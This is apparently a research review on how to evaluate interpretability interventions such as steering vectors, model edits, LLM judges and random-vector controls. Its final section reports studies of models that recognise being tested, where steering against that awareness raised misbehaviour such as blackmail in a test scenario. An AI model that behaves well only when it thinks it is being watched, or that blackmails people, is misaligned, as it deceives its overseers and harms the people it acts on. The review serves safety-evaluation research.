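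The correction for chance can matter a lot. Bodin and colleagues compared the judge with a separate classifier on 45,200 answers to harmful requests and found 94.9% agreement. Each method put about nine tenths of the answers in one category, which was the same for both, so they would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.74, only slightly higher than for the refusals.

Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the judges have to make. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, six models labelled other models' responses to an instruction to leave values out of their reasoning. The six agreed closely on whether a response resisted or complied (a kappa of 0.90), but much less on which of three kinds of compliance it showed (0.41).

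Even perfect agreement between the judges would not show that they are right. Jafari and colleagues did not compare either judge with people, but they treat the judges' scores as ground truth when they test whether signals inside the steered model can predict success. The signals explained 47% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 54% in Gemini's, but these percentages could be just as high if both judges were only counting keywords. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) avoids this problem by using human labels. If a model supplied the reference labels, a judge that made the same mistakes as that model would be marked correct for them.

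### What happens when the judge is told the hypothesis

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the judges received a note with each item explaining what it was meant to probe. The paper acknowledges that this tells the judges what the study expects. To measure the effect, it had them relabel 216 responses twice, once with the original prompt and once without the note. With the note, they reproduced the original label 96.3% of the time, so about 4% of labels changed through ordinary inconsistency. Without the note, they reproduced it only 86.6% of the time.

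The difference of 9.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 14.4) varied by type of item. It was 5.6 points for items that asked models to reveal their reasoning, 6.9 for items that conflicted with a model's values, and 16.7 for items that asked models to suppress values in their reasoning. The last group had the finest distinctions between labels, which suggests that the note matters most when the response can be interpreted in more than one way.

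The experiment doesn't establish which labels were better. The note may have biased the judges towards the expected answer, or it may have helped them understand an ambiguous item. In a steering experiment, the important question is whether judges get different information in different conditions. In the same paper's experiment on steering a Llama model towards asking clarifying questions instead of answering, the items and judging procedure were the same at every strength. A note that made judges more willing to label responses as clarifying questions would have raised the rate at every strength, so it would not easily explain a rise from 0% at one extreme to 86% at the other. Telling judges which answers were steered could produce such a rise even if steering had no effect.

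*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) has a design that could separate bias from helpful context. The design is based on the blinding of assessors in clinical trials. Judges rate the same answer with and without the context that might sway them, so any difference comes from the context or from random variation in the judge. They also rate answers already known to be correct or wrong, which tests whether the ratings track quality. To apply this design to steering, researchers would give the judge the same output once with no label and once labeled "steered" or "unsteered", and some of the labels would be false.

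Blinding makes ratings worse if it hides something the judge needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that receive only the output and a list of possible defects with judges that also receive the facts or requirements the output should respect. A judge without the instruction can't tell that an answer about Beijing should have been about Alabama. AxBench sensibly gives the judge the instruction only for the instruction score and the concept only for the concept score. None of its prompts includes the steering method or strength.

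People can overlook what a judge's prompt reveals. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) hid from its judges which system had written each text, but showed them the true condition of each test item, as the original study had done with human raters. An audit then found that the prompt also contained information that no human rater had received. Another safeguard is to mix the conditions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* presents treatment and control pairs in one stream, so that annotators can't infer the answer from the batch.

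### Do judges favour their own kind?

Researchers have often reported that language models prefer their own writing, but a model that writes better than others should give itself higher scores even if it is unbiased. Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) separated bias from writing quality with a task that involves no writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated every selection on a seven-point scale. Each model had recognisable habits of selection but no style of its own.

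Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the preference vary between judges.

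Labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second. All ten judges scored higher with the first label, and it made almost no difference whether the label was true. Judges of steering experiments should therefore not learn which model wrote an answer.

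The blind result doesn't rule out a preference for familiar prose, because the task contained no prose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* offers some evidence on ordinary text. Its judges did not know which model had written each response, and the paper compared how often each judge disagreed with the consensus on its own responses and on other models' responses. The differences ranged from −6.1 to +4.6 percentage points, and no judge disagreed consistently more or less often on its own responses. This is reassuring, but the judges were sorting responses into categories, which leaves less room for taste than scoring fluency does.

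In AxBench, the possible problem is less direct. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated text from Gemma models, so it was not rating its own answers. But it also wrote many of the feature labels and the example answers used to train LoRA and ReFT-r1. Methods trained on those examples might have an advantage when GPT-4o-mini decides whether an answer includes a concept. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without such examples. Nobody has measured this advantage, and it would have to be very large to explain the difference between 0.615 and 0.165. Repeating the ratings with a judge from another model family would be an easy way to test for it.

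### Scoring explanations without reading them

Language models also rate the labels of sparse autoencoder features before anyone uses the features for steering. In a common method called fuzzing, a scorer model receives a feature's label (usually called an explanation) and a set of short texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The feature was active in only some of the texts, and the explanation gets a high score if the scorer can tell these from the rest.

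Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule could do this without the explanation or even the text. The rule works because of how Neuronpedia's software chooses which tokens to mark. In texts where the feature is active, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation. In inactive texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation per active text, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach that threshold, so inactive texts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

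Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a text has exactly the fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 features of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. The stored runs did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by reimplementing the software's marking rule. Running a fixed version of the software gave the same marks.

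The rule has to be given the fixed number, which might seem unfair, so Chen found a second rule that uses only the marks in a run. It answers "yes" for texts with fewer than the largest number of marks. This rule reached 0.905, but Chen had found it by looking at the data. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive.

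This shows that the test can be passed without reading the explanation, but the language models don't seem to have used the counting shortcut. Chen rebuilt the texts so that the marks followed the same pattern in both groups. The counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, which is chance, while a Llama scorer's changed by only 0.001. A Gemini scorer may have used a different shortcut. Active texts usually have a mark on the middle token, and the Gemini scorer was 24 percentage points less likely to accept those that didn't. The Llama scorer showed no clear difference, which suggests that texts without a middle mark aren't simply harder to judge.

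Chen also tested whether such position cues change which features rank highest. With a commercial model called Jev as the scorer, the rankings of 49 features on the stored texts and on texts without the position cue had a correlation of 0.73. By the preregistered criterion, this did not show that the cue harmed the ranking. It is weak evidence that the ranking was unharmed, because in all 200 attempts the test also failed to detect a position cue that Chen had planted.

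Chen recommends reporting every published score alongside the best score that a rule can achieve without the explanation. Chen also recommends cutting texts at random positions, marking inactive texts in the same pattern as active ones, and, when the scorer predicts activations, reporting how well it does within each text. A further check is to give the scorer another feature's explanation. On texts without the position cue, Jev's token-by-token predictions of activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true values when it had the right explanation and 0.013 when it had another feature's.

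The same check would work when a language model judges steering. The judge could score each answer for both the steered concept and a concept from another item, without being told which is which. If an answer about finches scores as highly for "cavalry" as for "ornithology", the "ornithology" score is not evidence that steering added that concept.

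## Measurements of behaviour and task performance

Researchers don't need raters if they measure something a program can calculate, such as the probability of an answer or the number of correct answers. These measures take little effort, are repeatable, and avoid the bias that can arise when raters know the hypothesis. But researchers still have to choose what to measure, and with each choice they assume something about how the number relates to the trait.

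### What four common measures assume

The most sensitive measure is the difference in log-probability between two answers, which equals the difference in their logits if each answer is a single token. It can detect changes too small to alter the model's answer, so it can show that a component contributes partially to the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda consider detecting such partial contributions crucial in exploratory patching. The measure is valid only if the two chosen answers capture the behaviour of interest.

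Multiple-choice accuracy registers only whether the correct answer comes out ahead. The probability of the correct answer falls somewhere in between. With two possible answers and a gap of d in favour of the correct one,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose one intervention raises the gap d from −6 to −4 and another raises it from −1 to 1. Both raise the gap by 2, but the first raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2% to 1.8%, while the second raises it from 27% to 73%. Only the second increases accuracy.

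Whether an effect is measured by probability or by logit difference can change what a study finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used patching to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the fact's subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 by logit difference. With a second way of corrupting the prompts, the ratios were 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. Each measure has its advantages. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logits reveal components that push an answer down even when its probability is too close to zero to show the effect, while probabilities show how an answer ranks against the whole vocabulary.

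For free text, the simplest measure is how often a behaviour or word appears. In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues proposed an "intervention success rate", which checks whether a word appears in the output, and tested it on ten topics, such as coffee and yoga. This assumes that the word and the concept occur together, which favours some methods over others. The most successful methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, treat each word or word piece in the vocabulary as a feature, so they intervene directly on what is counted. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans as well, and the measure counted text about beans as a failure.

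A model that writes "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" also succeeds by this measure, so Bhalla and colleagues plotted success against coherence. When coherence stayed within one point of the unsteered average, the two lens methods succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time.

Judging an intervention by scores on a practical task assumes that the test resembles real use. The scores also need a baseline, because models can pass by accident. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), unsteered models complied with roughly 2% to 12% of instructions that were not in their prompts.

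### When the answer letters change

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used judgments about social norms to examine a less obvious weakness of multiple-choice tests of steering. Each item describes a behaviour in a context, and the model has to classify the behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

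They built a steering vector in the usual way from pairs of such items, using the activations just before the answer. They always labelled the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so at that point the model is about to answer C for the chef and A for the engineer. The vector could therefore represent "expected rather than taboo" or "C rather than A". A test that uses the same letters can't distinguish these, because both predict a shift towards C.

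Gao and colleagues then kept the vector, layer and strength constant and asked one set of new questions in four answer formats. For each question, they measured how far steering moved the log-probability gap towards the intended label and subtracted the shift caused by random vectors of the same length. They then divided the average of these differences by their spread across questions.

| Answer format | Answer that means "expected" | Standardised effect | Positive results out of 12 |
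|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | C | 4.94 | 12 |
| Reversed letters | A | 0.00 | 6–8 |
| Direct words | "expected" | 5.49 | 12 |
| Opaque codewords, defined in the prompt | "wug" | 4.71 | 12 |

The 12 results come from four models and three pairs of labels. The count for reversed letters varies with the random vector used for comparison.

If the taboo–expected vector only made the model judge behaviours as more expected, reversing the letters would make no difference. If it only raised C relative to A, it would push the model towards "taboo" after the reversal. The average of zero could therefore come from two influences that cancel out, which fits the mixed signs of the individual results. The positive effects without letters also suggest that the vector does more than raise C. So when an effect vanishes under reversal, the original score was no evidence for the trait, though the trait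 may still be present.

To separate the two influences, Gao and colleagues tried every assignment of the three letters. For each, they measured the shift towards the letter that originally meant the target and the shift towards the letter that now meant it. With the original assignment, steering moved the gap by 4.63, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over its alternative by about 100. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the original letter was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the new letter ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

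They also shuffled the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect weakened with the new symbols but partly carried over from C to Z and 3, and it depended more on the symbol than on its row. When they built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, the effect on the original letters' probabilities fell by 98%. The new vector had no strong effect on meaning either, so it was not a better vector for the trait.

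They had more success when they built a vector under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six and rescaled the result to the original length. This reduced the influence of the letters in all four models. The effect on direct word answers rose from 2.85 to 3.91, but the effect with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so a researcher who tested only with the original letters would have concluded that the new vector was worse.

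A second steering method, which intervenes on selected attention heads, gave the same pattern in the three models where it worked. But the problem does not occur in every model or dataset. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the effect mainly followed the letters in three models but the meaning in Qwen. On a third dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning however the letters were assigned. This may be partly because that experiment used earlier layers in three of the four models, and the letters had the most influence in later layers. A simple precaution is to assign the letters at random both when building a vector and when testing it, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) does.

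### From multiple choice to free text

Swapping the letters doesn't show whether the behaviour changes when there is no list of options. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered a Llama model towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming. Its answer was "yes" when the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, but without the options its answer was that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

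They proposed that evaluations should use open-ended contexts, take account of the model's confidence, allow comparisons between behaviours and include a baseline. Confidence matters because a single sampled answer can hide a change. A model steered towards short-sightedness still said it would prefer "the latter option", a better car next year. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so the model could easily have chosen "immediate" in another sample.

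Their own measure only partly meets the first requirement. It takes answers written by GPT-4 and compares their log-probabilities with and without steering. This shows whether steering made a given answer more likely, but the steered model might never write anything like it.

Later work has confirmed that multiple-choice and free-text tests can disagree. Gao and colleagues tested previously published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) on two Llama models. Three judge models scored the free text from 0 to 10, and their scores closely matched human ratings on a sample. The hallucination vector worked in both formats on average, raising the free-text score by 1.60. The refusal vector had a large effect in multiple choice but no clear effect in free text (−0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18), even though the free-text test applied it at twice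 the strength. The sycophancy vector did not work in multiple choice but raised the free-text score by 1.11.

Swapping the answer letters A and B left the refusal vector's multiple-choice effect almost unchanged, so the letters don't explain the vector's failure. The free-text prompts may have given the model little room to change, since one judge recorded an average change of exactly zero.

An effect can replicate well on new multiple-choice questions and still not transfer to free text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering settings for seven behaviours in four models, fixed them, and then tested them on new multiple-choice questions. The effects on the old and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, but transfer to free text was uneven. This may be partly because a vector built from answer letters is the wrong one for free text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026)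 notes that free text has no single token that represents the answer, so researchers have to choose whether to take activations before the response, at its last token, or averaged over all of it.

### Edited facts outside the usual test

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. The methods corrected an average of only 38.5% of a Llama model's wrong answers, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Success also fell sharply on two established benchmarks, from 96% to 44% and from 97% to 56%, so the paper's new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

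The usual test differs from real use in four ways. It uses the exact wording of the question in the edit, without further instructions. It uses "teacher forcing", feeding the model the correct answer token by token and checking its prediction of each next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model receives "Wilhelm" before it has to produce "Conrad", even if it would have begun with another name. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches.

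Yang, Sun and colleagues varied these conditions on 3,000 questions with a newer Llama model. Each row in the table of their results changes one more condition. FT-M retrains part of the model, ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights thought to store the fact, and GRACE and WISE add extra memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
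| Model continues from its own tokens | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Judge model replaces partial credit | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Model decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The paper's abstract emphasises teacher forcing, but the stopping rule affects these figures far more. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This makes the edited model unreliable to use, but the edit may still have changed the fact, so whether it counts as a failure depends on which of the two is being claimed. The lower figures measure usable answers and probably understate how many facts changed.

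Real use also involves many edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, success averaged about 9% across methods, and FT-M, at 40.5%, accounted for most of that average.

Teacher forcing can be very misleading when a model reasons before it answers. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit meant to make a model identify a picture of the UNAM Central Library as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit scored almost perfectly. When the model generated its own text, it correctly identified the library in its reasoning and explicitly rejected the edited fact.

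A model may give the correct answer in its own words without having learned the fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed such negation tests on all four datasets. Editing with "is not English" had much the same result as editing with "is English". This suggests that the edits mostly link the name to the word "English". Negation can reveal such a shortcut because, like reversing the answer letters, it changes the correct answer without removing the shortcut. The test is informative only if the model handled negation well before the edit.

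### Better than a prompt?

Even a realistic test doesn't show that an intervention was worth using. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, which need no theory of the model's internals, to measure how much such a theory adds in practice. They argue that these comparisons would also give the field a clear signal of success, as benchmarks already do elsewhere in machine learning.

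The main objection, from defenders of basic science, is that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and do not want to require every paper to be immediately useful. Their standard best suits papers that claim to offer a better way to control models.

How well an intervention works can depend on the behaviour being measured. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering a Llama model scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting it. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. A plausible explanation is that naming a person in a prompt lets the model use everything it knows about them, while a single added direction does not.

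### Better predictions and better actions

A theory might also help people choose between interventions. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested this by assessing the accuracy of an estimate separately from the quality of the action it leads to. One set of experiments used a known circuit in GPT-2. After "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the model should favour "Bob", and earlier research had identified 13 attention heads that affect this choice. The task was to choose which heads to ablate so that Bob's lead over Alice would fall by a target amount, such as one logit. The loss was the average distance from the target across prompts.

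Some heads compensate when others are missing. A model of the circuit that included interactions between groups of heads predicted the average effects of new ablations with an error of 0.395, compared with 0.486 for a model that only added up the heads' separate effects. But the ablations chosen with the interaction model were hardly any better, with a loss of 1.015 compared with 1.016.

The average was the wrong thing to predict. An ablation that lowers Bob's lead by exactly one logit on every prompt has a loss of 0. One that lowers it by zero on half the prompts and by two on the other half has the same average effect but a loss of 1, which is no better than doing nothing. If Y is the effect on a prompt, μ its average and t the target,

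loss = average of |Y − t| = |μ − t| + J

Here J is the extra loss from variation between prompts. Even knowing μ exactly for every ablation was enough to identify the best one in only 3 of 30 cases.

Erramilli then used the same calibration data to predict the loss directly. In a confirmatory test with a target of one logit, this gave a loss of 0.891, compared with 1.093 for predictions of the average effect and 1.000 for doing nothing. Erramilli had chosen this target because a pilot looked favourable. With a target of half a logit, the method's loss was still lower than that of predicting the average, but 46% higher than that of doing nothing. On a copying task in a Qwen model, its loss was 9% lower than that of predicting the average and half that of doing nothing.

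Another task shows why outside baselines matter. A monitor had to decide which requests to block or send for review, and its loss depended on the harm it missed. A probe of the model's activations, weighted by the severity of each request, had a loss of 2.155. The model's own preference for "block" over "allow", weighted the same way, had a loss of 1.744, almost the lowest possible. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the first results. On a separate task, finding backdoors in code, activation probes did better than prompting the model for a suspicion score.

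Beating a baseline doesn't establish why a method works. Gao and colleagues compared their steering vector with one of the same length, built using only the directions that most increase one answer letter's score relative to another's. They used no theory of social norms to build this second vector, yet it moved the letters' probabilities about twice as far (0.417 compared with 0.215). A test scored by those letters would have ranked it higher for reasons unrelated to norms.

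Conversely, accurate knowledge of a mechanism may not lead to a useful action. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, the predicted average effects of unseen ablations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true averages. However, the model's loss was 1.076 under the ablations chosen from those predictions, and it would have been 0.750 if the model had been left alone, which was not among the options.

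## Comparison with random and unrelated interventions

Adding a vector to a model's activations pushes them in a particular direction and also away from their normal values. A theory about what the vector represents concerns only the direction, but any large enough push can change behaviour, because later layers then receive activations unlike those in training. Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones measures both effects together. To separate them, researchers check how much of the effect a matched control (an equally large but irrelevant change) produces.

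### From lenient to strict controls

The most lenient comparison is with no intervention at all. It shows that the intervention changed something, but not that the direction mattered.

Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer tests whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. This control is easy to beat because a random vector typically moves the activation very little along any single direction that the model uses. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√d in absolute value, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. If a politeness vector has a length of 10, a random vector of the same length moves the activation only about 10/64, or 0.16, along the politeness direction.

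Random vectors often have little effect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved the judge models' scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the strength used for the real vectors, although this was a small check with a single random seed. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong repeated an experiment from the post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*. The post's vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random vector gave scores of 78 and 24.

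The commenter also tried two narrower vectors. The "evaluator-only" vector raised power-seeking to 42, and the "criterion-only" vector lowered it to 13. The original vector and both narrower ones reduced agreeableness, but the random vector did not, so the random control could not have shown which part of the original contrast mattered.

A stricter control is a vector built by the same method from an unrelated contrast. If the politeness vector comes from 50 pairs of polite and rude prompts, the control could come from 50 pairs in which one prompt is about cats and the other about dogs. Both vectors are differences between activations on real text, so they lie along directions in which the model's activations vary, whereas a random vector mostly does not. If the cat–dog vector also makes answers more polite, the effect doesn't depend on the pairs being about politeness.

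For ablations, the strictest control in common use matches the size of the change at every token. The researcher calculates the numbers the ablation would add to the activation, scrambles them, and adds the result in the same place.

### How many controls a claim needs

Suppose a researcher compares a targeted vector with m control vectors. If the theory is wrong and the targeted vector is just one more vector of the same kind, its effect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1. This gives a simple test:

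p = (1 + number of controls at least as extreme) / (1 + number of controls)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator represents the targeted vector. With five controls, the smallest possible p is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the targeted vector has a hundred times the effect of any control. With twenty controls, it is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one of the twenty matches the targeted vector's effect, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. "Extreme" means large in the predicted direction if the theory predicts one, and large in either direction if it does not.

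The same kind of floor can make a positive result impossible. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations predict later events in a story better than the text so far does. One secondary analysis involved 1,300 tests, each based on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, so no p-value could be lower than 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. But the correction for running so many tests required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004, so no effect could have passed, however large. Jung and colleagues noticed this and did not treat the lack of significance as evidence that there was no effect.

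The rank test also assumes that the controls were tuned in the same way as the targeted vector. Researchers often try many layers and strengths, keep the combination at which the targeted vector works best, and run the controls only there. This gives the targeted vector an advantage even if its direction is no better than the controls' directions. Repeating the search for every control would be fairer.

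### Random vectors that change behaviour

Jung and colleagues also ran a steering experiment in which the random control had a substantial effect. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations of an OLMo model, whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning a change in the relations between characters. They then added or subtracted a direction derived from the classifier while the model wrote new stories, 100 for each condition and strength. Another language model labelled the events without information about the condition.

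| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The numbers are changes in the average share of social events, in percentage points, compared with no steering. The 95% intervals for the random direction were −11.2 to −1.9 at the lower strength and −12.9 to −2.7 at the higher one. Steering in a random direction therefore made the stories less social, so part of the fall under negative steering may have come from the disturbance itself, which would also have offset part of the rise under positive steering. The targeted direction still had a much larger effect than the random one. At strength 16, its effects relative to the random direction were +23.7 points for positive steering and −17.8 points for negative steering.

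However, Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, which they acknowledge is a limited control. With a single control, the rank test can't give a p-value below 0.5. They report p < 0.001, but their test treats the stories as the sample. It shows that the social direction and this random direction have different effects, but gives little evidence about how the social direction compares with random directions in general. Adding more stories would not change that.

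The opposite effects of adding and subtracting the direction are separate evidence that the intervention was not simply damaging the model. In a pilot with a Gemma model, by contrast, both adding and subtracting the direction made stories less social at higher strengths, and much of the text broke down, as one would expect if the intervention were only disrupting the model.

A study of chest X-rays shows how much a random intervention can improve measured performance. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) asked three medical models whether each of 624 X-rays showed pneumonia. They converted the logits for "Yes" and "No" into a score and counted anything above 0.5 as a diagnosis of pneumonia. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of pneumonia cases found and the share of pneumonia diagnoses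 that were right.

One steering vector came from statements about pneumonia and another from X-rays with and without it. A third, made from "Yes"-style and "No"-style prompts, was a control for a general tendency to say yes. In the model MedGemma, the text vector raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868 and the image vector raised it to 0.859, but the yes/no control raised it most, to 0.873.

This happened because steering moved the scores across a badly placed threshold, and moving the threshold instead worked just as well. When Farina and colleagues chose a threshold for each condition on a separate set of images, MedGemma scored 0.891 without steering and between 0.885 and 0.899 with it.

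They also tested 20 random vectors for each of the nine combinations of model and steering vector. With CheXOne, all three steering vectors performed within or near the range of the random ones. With MedGemma, the text vector did better than the random vectors at the fixed threshold, so it had a specific effect on the scores, but it did not improve diagnosis once the threshold was right.

Beating all 20 controls gives p = 0.048 for a single comparison, but there were nine. Dividing 0.05 by nine to correct for this gives a threshold of 0.0056, which would take 179 controls per comparison to reach. The random vectors were also at a disadvantage, because Farina and colleagues had chosen the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength for each steering vector and used the same settings for its controls.

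The only clear improvement after recalibration was in the third model, NV-Reason. Its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the text vector and 0.873 with the image vector. But a model would also score 0.769 by diagnosing pneumonia in every image. Since 390 of the 624 X-rays were pneumonia cases, such a model would find every case and be right 62.5% of the time, and the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.625 is 0.769. The gains are real, but before the intervention the model was apparently not separating sick from healthy patients at its chosen threshold. The yes/no control also raised F1, to 0.798. The comparison with random vectors used the fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how much of the recalibrated gain random vectors would have produced.

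### Steering against evaluation awareness

Controls matter most when developers use steering to decide whether a model is safe. A model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave worse in real use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers use steering to try to suppress the recognition inside the model and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

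*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of online posts, reports that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became more active during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic steered against some of these features and against vectors built from pairs such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario". The model mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the features included "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", and that they were active on a set of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

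Similar steering on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, again reduced the mentions but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua tentatively suggests that Anthropic had changed the training so that the model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that accompanied the model), Anthropic compared several steering vectors with random controls. One vector, built from a contrast between testing and ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of being tested. The card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that "the other vectors, and random controls, had substantially smaller effects" on both measures.

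This is better evidence than a comparison with the unsteered model alone, because it shows that an arbitrary intervention did not have the same effect. But the other vectors also had much smaller effects, so the result depends on one vector out of several. If a researcher tries five vectors and reports the strongest, the fair comparison is with the strongest of five random vectors.

The random controls also don't show why the successful vector worked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from the card. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or asking itself whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing that question would also make it less careful with real requests. Another passage of the card partly supports the second explanation. Anthropic found that a feature for awareness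 of being tested also became active when the model was stuck on a problem and believed that the problem was impossible or the environment was broken. Steering against that feature might therefore suppress a more general suspicion that something is wrong.

The steering also may not have removed the model's awareness of being tested. According to thezvi, it made the model say less about being tested but, with some qualifications, had little effect on unspoken awareness. A commenter on Hua's post had raised this possibility for Opus 4.5. Steering that stops a model from mentioning a test may have changed its willingness to say controversial things, or its awareness of what influences its decisions.

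The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then tried the method on GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary of the team's LessWrong post, reports that the researchers followed Anthropic in steering at all layers at once and used the blackmail test. They also monitored the model's scores on mathematics and software tool use to check that steering had not badly damaged it.

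Their controls were vectors built in the same way as the targeted ones, but from unrelated pairs of sentences. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". The vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a targeted vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and to frequent remarks that the situation was a test.

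An unrelated vector can be a useful control even if it affects the model's behavior, just as a placebo is useful even when patients who take it improve. If a vector derived from a sentence about shelves changes the rate of blackmail as much as one derived from a sentence about evaluations, the size of the effect is no evidence that the targeted vector works through evaluation awareness. Smith concludes that developers should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they are not neutral, but without that baseline developers would not see that the two effects are the same size.

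The result is compatible with the small effects of Anthropic's random controls. A vector from two real sentences is a stricter control than a random vector, for the geometric reason given earlier. The models were also different, and GLM-5 may be easier to disturb.

The shelf vector might also be more relevant than it looks. It changed how often the model said it was being tested, and blackmail fell when those remarks became common. That fits the theory that awareness of being tested restrains blackmail, if the vector happens to overlap with a direction for that awareness. Researchers could check by removing the shared part from the shelf vector and steering again. But the relationship was less simple for some vectors, where steering reduced both the remarks about testing and the misbehaviour in answers without such remarks. Effects also sometimes reversed as steering strength rose.

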